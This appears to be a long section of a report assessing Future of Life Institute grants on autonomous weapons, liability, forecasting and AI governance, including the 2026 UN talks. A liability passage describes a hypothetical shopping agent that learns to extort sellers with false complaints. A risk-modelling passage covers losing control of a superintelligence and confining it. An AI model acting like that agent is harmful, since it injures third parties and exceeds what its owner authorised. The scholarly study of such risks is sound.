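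The Harpy, an Israeli drone, is a harder case. It circles for hours until it detects a radar signal and then dives into the source. The type of target is narrow, but the commander may not know where the radar will be or what will be near it. The Harpy could pass the test if an army used it for 20 minutes over a small area of sea, and would probably fail if it spent most of a day over a populated region. A treaty based on this test could not only list forbidden models, because whether a weapon passes depends on how an army uses it.

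### How Roff built the dataset

Kumar (2016) reports in *AI Researcher Heather Roff* that in three years of talks, delegates typically mentioned only two or three deployed weapons systems, such as the Harpy and the counter-rocket system. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, asked for more data, and Roff began compiling it from public sources.

Roff and Moyes describe the method in a set of project slides, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*. They started with the five largest arms exporters: the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France. They then took the largest manufacturers in each country from a list of the world's top 100 arms companies and looked up the systems those companies produced. The slides give a running total of 256 systems, and Kumar gives 284.

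Roff coded each system on about 20 variables. Most were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a weapon could navigate, rank targets or change its own goals, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Fire control had a scale from 0 to 4. She combined the main variables into three indices:

- **Self-mobility** covers moving, navigating, homing in on a target and operating for long periods.
- **Self-direction** covers finding, identifying and ranking targets.
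- **Self-determination** covers deciding to engage, sharing information automatically, planning, changing goals and learning.

Each index is a weighted sum with a maximum of 1. In its simplest form, the score is the total weight of the capabilities a weapon has, divided by the total weight of all capabilities in the index. With equal weights, a missile that can move, navigate and home in, but cannot stay in the air for long, would score 0.75 for self-mobility. Roff and Moyes meant the scores to show trends and relative differences, so a weapon that scores 0.8 is not necessarily twice as autonomous as one that scores 0.4.

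Most "smart" weapons scored high on self-mobility and self-direction, but few if any had self-determination. Roff thought development was heading towards better target identification, communication and learning, because armies wanted to give weapons more and vaguer tasks. If so, newer weapons would gain the abilities rarest in 2016. Learning is also the hardest ability to reconcile with the briefing paper's predictability requirement.

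The dataset fulfilled only part of the proposal. Nearly all its main variables describe what a weapon can do, not how people control it. They leave out operators' training, the information commanders receive and the rules for using a weapon, all of which matter in Roff and Moyes's own framework. Public sources also reveal little about classified capabilities, and the countries selected did not include Israel, which makes the Harpy.

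Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016) announced in December that the database was available on Arizona State University's website. Roff describes it as the first dataset on automation in weapons systems. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, covered a similar subject in *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), which is organised by type of weapon, including air defences, robotic sentry guns, guided munitions and loitering weapons.

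### Control or "appropriate human judgment"?

The US government preferred to speak of "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force. Roff compared this with meaningful human control in a paper for the CCW's review conference in December 2016, *Meaningful Human Control or Appropriate Human Judgment?*

Roff's later essay for CERL summarised her conclusion that the two positions are essentially the same. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual places the duties to spare civilians and avoid disproportionate harm on persons, not on weapons. A commander cannot hand those duties to a machine, and so needs enough control to fulfil them. US doctrine also distinguishes positive control, which ensures that forces carry out authorised orders, from negative control, which prevents unauthorised use. Both depend on who may authorise force and how much of the task they may delegate. Roff thought the real dispute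 was over the limits of delegation, whichever phrase a government used.

Article 36's summary of the paper emphasized restrictions more. Article 36 argued that if the law requires humans to make these decisions, autonomous weapons must be seriously limited, and weapons that can learn are unacceptable because commanders could not know their likely effects. The United States could agree with Roff about legal duties but reject this conclusion by arguing, for example, that enough testing would let a commander judge a learning system, or that engineers could stop the learning before deployment.

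FLI deserves only part of the credit for this paper. Roff says Canada's Department of National Defence supported the work. According to Article 36, the paper also built on two workshops in Arizona, one of them part of the FLI project.

### Objections to the concept

The most common complaint is that "meaningful" is vague. Roff and Moyes replied that the word only marks a question governments still have to answer. In their view, deciding how much predictability, information or accountability is sufficient was a political choice. Roff later wrote that Moyes had privately called the concept political, a way to get states to negotiate. That is a good defence of a phrase for opening talks, but engineers and commanders must be able to determine from a legal rule whether a particular weapon is allowed.

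Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016) proposed defining the weapons at issue as those that operate without the necessary forms of human control. This would give a treaty a simple structure, but states would still have to agree on which forms of control are necessary. Amoroso and Tamburrini tried to make the requirement more exact in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*.

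The element of timely action is especially loose. Roff and Moyes wrote that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that another system or process could intervene instead of a human. This allowance is practical, since no person can react in a picosecond, but it means an automatic cut-off could count towards human control, which brings the concept close to ordinary safety engineering.

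A robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot suggested "meaningful human certification" as an alternative in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Certification means checking that a weapon performs well enough before anyone uses it. Roff and Moyes also wanted control to begin at the design stage, but they wanted a human judgement about each attack as well, because testers can establish how reliably a weapon recognises a tank but not whether a bus full of civilians will be beside it on the day.

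Another concern is that a demand for human control could favour older, cruder weapons. A soldier who fires an unguided mortar is involved in the decision, but may kill more civilians than a more accurate autonomous weapon would. Roff shares this concern but thinks it rests on a misunderstanding of her concept. Nobody physically controls an arrow or a shell in flight. She argues that control has always meant the rules and processes that people create for using force, and that campaigners, politicians and academics have often confused this with physically operating the weapon. After about ten years of debate, she wrote that she had not seen it produce much clarity.

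### FLI's own campaigns

FLI also campaigned against autonomous weapons itself. In July 2015, a few weeks after announcing the grants, it published an open letter in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. This letter was separate from the January one on research priorities. In July 2018, FLI published a pledge whose signatories promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2015 letter used Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control", but neither the letter nor the pledge was a grant or a product of Roff's project.

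The pledge came out in the same month as the 2018 awards, but FLI had restricted that round to AGI, and none of the ten awards was for autonomous weapons. Roff's grant was the only one in either round mainly about such weapons. Peter Asaro, who also campaigned for a ban, won a 2015 grant to study liability.

### From the briefing paper to the 2026 UN talks

The project reached its intended audience. According to their slides, Roff and Moyes testified at an ICRC expert meeting in March 2016 and at the CCW session in April. The slides also list a talk by Roff at a British defence ministry forum in October and a joint appearance at an event hosted by Canada during the December review conference.

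It is much harder to show that the grant changed governments' positions. In an April 2016 speech, recounted in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons systems*, the head of the ICRC's arms unit already described broad agreement among states that humans must retain control over weapons and the use of force. Other groups were also promoting the concept. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), which was not a product of the grant, went to delegates at the same April session.

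The CCW operates by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the group's Dutch chair developed a draft from 2024 onwards. In September 2025, 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did.

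*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported during the group's last session, in September 2026, that US and Russian resistance had put an agreement in doubt. The group did adopt a text, but a weaker one. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) summarises a *Washington Post* investigation, which found that US and Russian diplomats had removed several provisions in the final 15 hours. These included a requirement that AI weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" way and provisions on ethics and on human review of targets selected by AI. The *Post* relied on anonymous sources, and neither government answered its questions. Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

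The United States was revising its own policy at the same time. The 2023 version had requirements for human judgement similar to those dropped from the UN draft. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the policy within 90 days, but the Pentagon had not released a new version by late September.

The CCW's members met in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots reported 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how that support failed to produce a treaty negotiation. Most states initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and reportedly also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions".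 Both expressions were gone by 3:30 on the last morning, 21 November. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal status open. They plan to take two years, according to Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* (2026).

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Max Tegmark, one of FLI's founders, called the result an "empty agreement". Drafting can now begin, but Russia and the United States can each still veto a binding result.

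Roff and Moyes had listed predictability and reliability first among their elements of control, and the same two words were in the draft before US and Russian diplomats removed them. Both are standard engineering terms, so the overlap does not show that the drafters took them from the briefing paper. A government statement citing the paper, or a drafter who remembered using it, would be much better evidence. Roff turned to other work after 2016. She spent a year at DeepMind and then took a post at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory (Roff 2018), and she later served as an expert on the project that produced the Pentagon's 2020 principles for ethical AI. Her work under the grant may have helped qualify her for that role, but she had been writing about autonomous weapons before FLI funded her.

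## The smaller 2015 grants on law, economics, forecasting and ethics

Eight other grants in the 2015 round paid for work on law, economics, forecasting and ethics. They totalled $836,272, a little over half of what Bostrom's strategy centre received. The Future of Life Institute listed Wallach's and Vardi's awards as conference and education grants and the other six as project grants.

| Investigator | Question | Amount | Main output |
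|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Asaro, The New School | Who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm? | $116,974 | A conference paper |
| Michael Webb, Stanford | How should taxes and subsidies change as machines take over work? | $76,318 | Two summer-programme courses |
| Seth Baum, Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | What would have to happen for a superintelligence to cause a catastrophe? | $100,000 | A graphical risk model |
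| Owen Cotton-Barratt, Centre for Effective Altruism and FHI | Which AI safety work should get money first? | $119,670 | Informal models and research outlines |
| Katja Grace, AI Impacts | When might human-level AI arrive, and how suddenly? | $49,310 | A survey of machine-learning researchers |
| Michael Wooldridge, Oxford | What would a code of ethics for AI research need? | $125,000 | A book by Paula Boddington |
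| Wendell Wallach, Yale and the Hastings Center | How can separate fields work together on safe AI? | $180,000 | Three workshops and a draft report |
| Moshe Vardi, Rice | What will AI do to jobs? | $69,000 | A one-day summit in Washington |

### Liability for machines that nobody can fully predict

In Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk Hopes These Researchers Can Save Us from Superintelligent AI*, Peter Asaro predicted that AI systems would be largely indifferent to people rather than hostile, but could still do great harm if their designers did a poor job. Liability law deals with unintended harm of this sort, for which somebody may still have to pay.

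Courts can assign liability for harm in several ways. Under negligence, people are liable if they failed to take reasonable care against a harm they could have foreseen. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for the harm a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. Employers are liable for the wrongs their staff commit at work. Criminal liability is harder to establish because it usually requires that someone acted knowingly or recklessly.

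Asaro's proposal mentions personal shopping assistants. Suppose a man tells one to furnish his flat as cheaply as possible and lets it learn from experience. After a few months, it learns to get better prices by posting false complaints about sellers and offering to withdraw them, and one seller goes out of business.

The owner never asked for this and had no particular reason to expect it, so a negligence claim against him is weak. He is also not liable as an employer, because the assistant is not an employee who can commit a legal wrong. The developer can argue that the software had no defect when it left the company, and that the behaviour came from what the assistant learned afterwards. The seller cannot sue the assistant, which has no money and no legal standing. The seller has suffered a loss and may have nobody to recover it from.

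The Future of Life Institute's *Regulating Autonomous Artificial Agents* traces the problem to two features of such systems. Their creators and users may be unable to predict what the systems will do, and the systems are not proper legal agents. Asaro planned to address this by distinguishing three meanings of "agent". A causal agent makes something happen; a legal agent can have rights and duties, as a company does; and a moral agent can understand that an act is wrong and deserve blame for it. A competent adult is all three. The shopping assistant caused the seller's loss, but it is neither a legal nor a moral agent, and legal responsibility normally falls on someone who is.

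One solution is strict liability, which would make the owner or developer pay regardless of fault. Victims would be compensated, and developers would have a strong reason to test their products. But developers would also pay for accidents that reasonable care could not have prevented, and some might keep useful products off the market. Asaro wanted rules that would avoid stifling innovation, so he had to take this drawback into account. Compulsory insurance would spread the cost of accidents, but insurers base prices on past losses, and a new kind of agent has no loss record.

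The gap in the law may also be narrower than the example suggests. A developer who cannot foresee a particular harm can often foresee that a system which learns without supervision will eventually do something harmful, so a court could find it negligent to release such a system without limits on what it may do. Legislators can also change the rules for products, as the European Union did in 2024 when it extended no-fault liability for defective products to software, including AI.

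Asaro presented *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* at a Stanford symposium in March 2016. The paper mostly frames the problem and describes the research to come. The Future of Life Institute also lists nine events that Asaro spoke at or took part in during the first year, including a White House workshop in New York. Only two have liability in their titles, and two others were about autonomous weapons.

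Asaro's main promise was a book-length publication with his theoretical results and recommendations for policymakers, but it does not seem to have appeared. This is a serious shortfall because the first-year paper explains why the law needs new rules but not what they should be.

### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

Seth Baum runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank that studies threats to civilisation. He wanted to analyse the risk from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Analysts normally estimate a risk from past cases, but Baum pointed out in Kumar's *AI Researcher Seth Baum* (2016) that computers "have never taken over the world and killed everyone before", so he had no past cases to work from.

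Baum worked with Tony Barrett and Roman Yampolskiy, according to GCRI's *FLI Artificial Superintelligence Project*. They borrowed the fault tree from engineers, who use it for systems such as nuclear plants. An analyst puts the disaster at the top of a diagram and works downwards, asking at each level what would have to happen first. If several things must all happen, the analyst joins them with an "and" and multiplies their probabilities, using an "or" instead when any one of them would be enough.

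Kumar gives the main questions in Baum's model. Is superintelligence possible, will humans build it, and will they lose control of it? Will they design it to be harmful, or will it develop harmful behaviour on its own? Will anything deter it, such as another AI or some human action? The following example uses invented probabilities for these questions. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

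- Superintelligence is possible: 80%.
- Humans build it: 50%.
- They lose control of it: 50%.
- It is harmful, either by design (20%) or because of what it later becomes (25%): 40%.
- Nothing deters it: 50%.

The fourth line joins two routes to harm with an "or". The chance that the system avoids both is 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%, so the chance that it takes at least one is 40%. Multiplying this by the other probabilities gives a 4% risk of catastrophe (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.04).

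The total risk matters less than how much each intervention would reduce it. If better testing halves the chance of losing control, the total falls by half, from 4% to 2%. If better design halves the chance that humans build a harmful system, from 20% to 10%, the total falls only to 3.25%, because the system can still become harmful later. A funder who can support only one of these projects would learn something from the comparison, even without much confidence in the 4% estimate.

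The method can also mislead. Suppose an analyst takes the 40% from AI projects in general, but the developers who lose control tend to be the careless ones, whose systems are harmful 60% of the time. The risk is then 6%, not 4%. A fault tree also includes only the routes to disaster its makers thought of, which is a bigger problem for a technology that doesn't exist than for a nuclear plant.

Barrett and Baum published their model in 2017 as *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis*. The model is a diagram of paths to catastrophe, focused on an AI that becomes superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself. They took its structure from existing literature and added points at which people could intervene. They did not calculate the probability of a catastrophe, but offered the diagram as a foundation for others to do so.

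The team put numbers into the model in a second paper, *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (2017). It covers a debate between Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who is more optimistic about the technology. They disagreed about whether humans could judge an AI's values, whether humans could give it good ones, and whether it might develop good ones by itself. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy found that the estimated risk depended heavily on whose judgement they used.

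They also considered confinement, or restricting an AI's contact with the outside world. How tightly to confine an AI depended on the balance between the first two disagreements. Tight confinement could give people more time to examine an AI's values, but it might make good values harder to instil if the AI has to learn them by dealing with people.

As expected, the model gives different answers under different assumptions, but two people who disagree about the overall risk can use it to find which step they disagree about. The $100,000 grant therefore produced a real result, though less than the "rigorous" evaluation of ways to make superintelligence safer described in the proposal.

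Yampolskiy also wrote two papers in 2016. One classified the ways an AI could become dangerous, and the other, written with Federico Pistono, discussed how someone might create a malevolent AI on purpose. The team had a draft of about 100 pages that it planned to turn into the first book on superintelligence risk analysis, but the book does not seem to have come out. In 2016, Baum told Kumar that researchers like him were not yet sure which policies they wanted.

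### The AI Impacts survey

The smallest of the eight grants went to AI Impacts, Katja Grace's very small project, and supported the best-known result. Grace (2015) explained in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the FLI grant and $8,700 from FHI would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website. She added that AI Impacts no longer urgently needed support.

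The Future of Life Institute summarised two lines of research. One compared the brain with supercomputers, using a benchmark of how quickly a machine can follow connections through a large network. This would help estimate when computers would be powerful enough to match a brain, given the right software. The other collected cases of abrupt progress in other technologies. If sudden jumps have been rare elsewhere, people need a specific reason to expect one in AI.

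Neither the summary nor the abstract mentions a survey, but Grace conducted one in 2016 with John Salvatier, Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. They published it in 2017 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* and thanked FHI, FLI and Open Philanthropy for supporting the work. FLI therefore deserves some credit, but nobody can say how much, especially since Evans had his own FLI grant.

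The team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) responded. The main question was when machines, without help, would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents gave the years by which they thought this had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Others gave the probability that it would happen by particular years. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

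The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061 and a 10% chance by 2025. Opinions varied widely. Researchers from Asia expected a 50% chance within 30 years, and those from North America within 74 years. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%.

Grace and her colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. The last two columns below give the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability.

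| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Machines better at every task | All occupations fully automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for tasks hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but in the 2023 survey it was 13 years earlier. The release of ChatGPT between the last two surveys is the obvious explanation, though the 2023 survey also covered researchers from more conferences, so a change in respondents may account for some of the difference.

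The last two columns are hard to reconcile. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, yet respondents put the two events several decades apart (77 years in 2016). The wording of the question evidently had a large effect on the answers, so any single date from these surveys is unreliable.

Some of the shorter-term forecasts were too late. The 2016 respondents expected AI to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, but language models were doing so by the end of 2022. People who build AI systems are not necessarily good at predicting when others will improve them, and people who cared about the subject may have been more likely to answer the survey.

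The survey is better evidence of what researchers believed than of what will happen. It was still useful in 2017, when anyone who raised the possibility of human-level AI had to answer the objection that serious researchers did not expect it. Many of the researchers surveyed expected it within their lifetimes, and a typical respondent thought disaster unlikely but possible.

### The other five projects

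**Michael Webb** set out to find the best taxes and subsidies for an economy in which machines do a growing share of the work. As fewer people have jobs, each worker has to support more people who don't, and high taxes discourage the effort that produces new technology. If a government taxes only wages and pays each unemployed person 30% of an average wage, it needs a tax of about 3% when nine in ten people have jobs, but 30% when only half do. In *AI Researcher Michael Webb*, Kumar (2016) lists just two outputs, both courses at a summer programme for gifted students that FLI funded separately. The promised analysis of the best policy path does not seem to have appeared. Webb later wrote a well-known paper on a different question, which occupations AI is likely to affect.

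**Moshe Vardi** held the Washington summit on technology and jobs that he had proposed, but on 12 December 2017 instead of that spring as planned. The Computing Research Association's *CRA Summit on Technology and Jobs* gives the event's aim as putting the subject on the national agenda, and limits attendance to 150. According to Kumar's *AI Researcher Moshe Vardi* (2016), Vardi chose six themes, including retraining, the decline of middle-income jobs and the power of a few large companies. The Computing Research Association posted videos of the talks and named 12 sponsors besides FLI, including Google and Microsoft Research, so the event may not have depended on FLI's $69,000.

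**Owen Cotton-Barratt** wanted to work out which kinds of AI safety research to fund first. If human-level AI is five years away, researchers should concentrate on urgent practical problems, but if it is 30 years away, they have time for theory. Long-term work is also risky because developers may switch to a different type of system after researchers have spent years making one type safe. *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar, 2016) describes informal models, a colleague's mathematical model of how money and staff turn into progress, and three outlines that Cotton-Barratt helped to write for the Oxford-Cambridge strategy centre. The full model, with estimated probabilities and recommendations for funders and policymakers, does not seem to have been published.

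**Michael Wooldridge's** project produced its main output on time. The philosopher Paula Boddington wrote *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, which Springer published in late 2017, according to the University of Oxford's *Events and News*. The book only lays the groundwork for a code, but the proposal had promised no more than that. In Kumar's *AI Researcher Michael Wooldridge* (2016), Boddington explains that writing a code is hard because professional codes assume that professionals control what they make. An engineer cannot excuse a collapsed building by saying that nobody knew it would fall, but an AI developer may honestly be unable to explain what a system did. Her partial answer was that developers should at least tell people how much they don't know.

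**Wendell Wallach** used the largest of the eight grants to bring together people working on similar problems in different fields. He held three workshops of 20 to 25 participants, including computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and experts on industrial accidents. Wallach told Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Wendell Wallach*, that at the second workshop, on giving machines human values, philosophers and social scientists tended to exaggerate the difficulties and computer scientists to underestimate them. The final report, *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, by Wallach, Gomes and colleagues, calls for an international congress on AI governance by November 2019 and for governments to rely mainly on voluntary standards, with laws where those fall short.

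In their report, Wallach and colleagues credit the workshops with a "seminal role" in creating an international community on AI safety and ethics, but they concede that the workshops' influence is impossible to measure. Their best evidence is testimony from participants. John Havens, for example, met several people at the first workshop who helped him with a large ethics initiative at the IEEE, an engineering association. But he was already running that initiative, and many other meetings on AI ethics were starting at the same time.

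Wallach had also promised a special report in the *Hastings Center Report*, an issue of a scholarly journal and two public symposia. The Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) records one public panel on the findings, held in New York that December. Neither the special report nor the journal issue seems to have been published. The available version of the final report still has "Draft" on every page.

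### What budgets of this size could buy

Open Philanthropy was surprised by how little many of the 2015 projects cost. Many lasted three years with an average budget of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost. Wallach's grant of $180,000 equals three years at that rate, and the other seven grants were smaller. If Asaro's grant had to last three years, he had about $39,000 a year, and his university could keep up to 15% of it.

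A grant of this size can pay for part of one person's time. It is most useful when an institution already pays the main salaries and the grant covers a defined extra task. Vardi was a professor with a professional association to host his summit, and FLI's contribution came to $460 for each of the 150 places. Wallach had about $60,000 per workshop, enough to bring 25 people together for a few days and pay some staff. Boddington was based in a computer science department and had one book to write.

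The missing outputs are mostly large pieces of synthesis: two books, an economic model, a set of funding priorities and a special report. These take months of uninterrupted work, often after the interesting part of the research is over. Lack of money is only one possible reason they are missing. Academics often promise more than they deliver, and some of these researchers may have found better uses for their time. But FLI had pressed its finalists to reduce their budgets, and some may have done so without reducing the work they promised.

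More money would not necessarily have produced better policy work. AI Impacts received the smallest of these grants, $49,310, and contributed to a survey that people still cite, partly because it asked a simple question that nobody else had put to so many machine-learning researchers. Two other funders also supported the survey, so $49,310 was not its total cost.

Open Philanthropy counted six policy and strategy projects in the round and was unenthusiastic about them. It thought at least some of them would probably have happened without the competition, and doubted that it would have wanted to fund them directly. It had reviewed them only briefly and had little confidence in this judgement. It published the judgement in April 2017, and the AI Impacts survey, Boddington's book and Vardi's summit all came later that year.

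## The 2018 grant to the Governance of AI Programme

FLI's main governance award of 2018 was a recommended $276,000 for the Governance of AI Programme, a team at FHI in Oxford run by political scientist Allan Dafoe. The award tied with a technical project as the largest of the round and made up about 14% of the money. Most of the small 2015 grants, by contrast, had paid for part of one academic's time.

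FLI listed Dafoe at Yale, although he had moved to FHI the year before. Open Philanthropy had helped to pay for the move through two gifts to Yale totalling $299,320. The gifts covered two full-time research assistants, travel, conferences, and salary and relocation costs for Dafoe's work in Oxford. *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of Dafoe's conference slides, gave both affiliations. Open Philanthropy later gave another $429,770 directly to Oxford for the same research. The Oxford team, by then calling itself GovAI, also treated FLI's grant as its own and listed the $276,000 as funding received in its annual report for 2018.

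### The four workstreams

The abstract on the Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme* (2023) page begins with AGI, as the rules of the round required. It cites the finding on extinction risk, evidently from the AI Impacts survey, which Dafoe had helped conduct. Dafoe argued that avoiding the worst outcomes would take institutions that did not yet exist, and that very few academics were working on how to design them. He proposed four lines of research on questions he called foundational. He does not justify them individually in the abstract, but the team's other writing suggests why each mattered.

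The first was Chinese AI research and policy thought. China's government had announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI, so an international agreement without China would leave out one of the main developers. Much of the evidence about its plans was available only in Chinese.

The second was the changing relationship between governments and AI companies. Zaidi and Dafoe noted in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that states funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies develop most AI. A government that wants to restrain AI therefore has to influence firms it does not own.

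The third was whether anyone could verify agreements on how countries develop and use AI. A state that cannot tell whether its rival is cheating has a reason to cheat too. Zaidi and Dafoe considered verification harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, because other countries can detect a nuclear test or a missile deployment without the owner's cooperation.

The last was the set of properties of AI that might shape states' choices, such as whether it helps attackers more than defenders and whether countries that fall behind can catch up. A government that expects a rival's lead to become permanent has a stronger reason to race.

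### Matching publications to the grant

The Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* page marks the round as completed and gives the abstracts, but does not list what the projects produced. The only way to connect publications to Dafoe's grant is to compare their subjects, dates and acknowledgements.

Jeffrey Ding published the best-known work on China, *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), in March 2018, four months before FLI announced the award and too early to be a result of the grant. He estimated each country's share of the world's AI capabilities from its hardware, data, research and commercial sector. China scored 17 out of 100 and the United States 33. China led only in data, and for the two countries to tie, data would have had to count more than four times as much as each of the other factors. After the award, Ding wrote a book chapter on the interests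 behind China's AI strategy and testified to the US Congress. His newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI had over 6,000 subscribers by the end of 2019, according to GovAI.

Jade Leung's 2019 Oxford thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, used the histories of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography to model how the relationship between the state, firms and researchers changes over the life of a strategically important technology. Leung, Dafoe and two colleagues were also studying the US government's "levers of influence" over AI companies, according to slides posted by the Future of Life Institute (2019). FLI clearly knew about that project, but hosting the slides does not show that it paid for the work.

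GovAI published the least on verification. Its annual reports for 2018 to 2020 list no publication mainly about checking whether states are keeping an agreement on AI. The closest in method was a 2020 report on how developers could make their claims about safety and privacy easier to check. But researchers at OpenAI led that report, and GovAI counted only three of its own researchers and six affiliates among the 59 authors.

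Zaidi and Dafoe came closer to international agreements. They studied attempts to put atomic energy under international control after the Second World War, including the plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations for the United States in June 1946. Negotiations with the Soviet Union had failed by the end of that year. They found that radical proposals could win official support, even from hard-headed strategists, but that the support was partly cynical and faded quickly. Their study is useful background for designing an AI treaty, but they do not explain how to verify one.

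The workstream on the properties of AI produced the most theory. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) is about the balance between attack and defence, and *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020) is about which technologies deserve a government's special attention. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) compared AI with electricity, which took decades to spread through armed forces and most helped countries with a strong civilian electrical industry. They used this history to question predictions that AI would transform war quickly and let rising powers leapfrog the United States.

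| Workstream | Closest publication | Date | Funding acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Ding, *Deciphering China's AI Dream* | March 2018 | None in the opening note |
| Governments and firms | Leung's thesis | 2019 | None in the abstract |
| Verification | Zaidi and Dafoe | March 2021 | None in the opening note |
| Properties of AI | Garfinkel and Dafoe | August 2019 | European Research Council |
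| Properties of AI | Ding and Dafoe, *The Logic of Strategic Assets* | 2020 | Ding's Stanford fellowship |
| Properties of AI | Ding and Dafoe, *Engines of Power* | 2021 | Ding's Stanford fellowship |

None of these acknowledgements mentions FLI. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers by Dafoe and others, acknowledges three other funders but not FLI. That omission is less surprising because the survey was not part of any of the four workstreams.

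GovAI thanked FLI in its annual reports for 2018, 2019 and 2020. The grant therefore supported the programme, and probably some of the work in the table, since the same few people were doing all of it. But these records don't show that it paid for any particular paper.

### When more spending helps the attacker

Military analysts often describe the balance between attack and defence as a ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the ratio is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe pointed out that this seems to imply that the ratio holds at higher levels of spending, so that $6 million would overcome $2 million. They argued that the balance can change as both sides spend more, even if their relative spending stays the same.

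They wrote the expected success of an attack as a function, F(A, D), of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D. How the balance scales depends on whether F goes up or down when A and D both increase in a fixed ratio.

A border wall is the simplest case. A wall along half the border achieves little because an invader can go around it. Doubling its length closes the gap and so more than doubles its value. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, and Germany went around it in 1940.

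Software flaws follow a similar pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender search for them independently. The attacker can use only those the defender has missed. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker can expect to have nine usable ones (100 × 0.1 × 0.9). If both find half, the number rises to 25. But if both find 90%, it falls back to nine, and at 99% it is about one.

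Garfinkel and Dafoe used the term "offensive-then-defensive scaling" for cases where extra effort at first helps the attacker find gaps, but eventually the defender covers nearly everything. AI tools that search for software flaws could therefore make attacks easier for a while and harder later.

Missile attacks probably lack the second phase. Let P be the chance that a defensive missile destroys its target, and Q the chance that an attacking missile hits if nothing stops it. When the defender can assign the same number of interceptors to each attacking missile, the expected number of hits is:

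Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

With 10 attacking missiles, 20 interceptors, P = 0.5 and Q = 0.8, the attacker can expect two hits. With 100 missiles and 200 interceptors, it can expect 20, which could destroy a ship able to survive two. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that a defender could put enough interceptors in the air to reverse this trend, partly because the interceptors would get in one another's way. They thought a reversal was more plausible with defensive drones, which can hover and coordinate.

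The software result depends on the two sides finding different flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledged that automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help the defender from the start. The example above also assumes that a flaw is fixed once the defender finds it, but many users are slow to install updates. Garfinkel and Dafoe did not say whether their results made war more or less likely, because scholars disagree about whether an advantage for attackers causes wars.

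### Which technologies count as strategic

An industry that a government calls "strategic" can expect money and protection, so the label matters. Ding and Dafoe proposed to decide who deserves it with a formula:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

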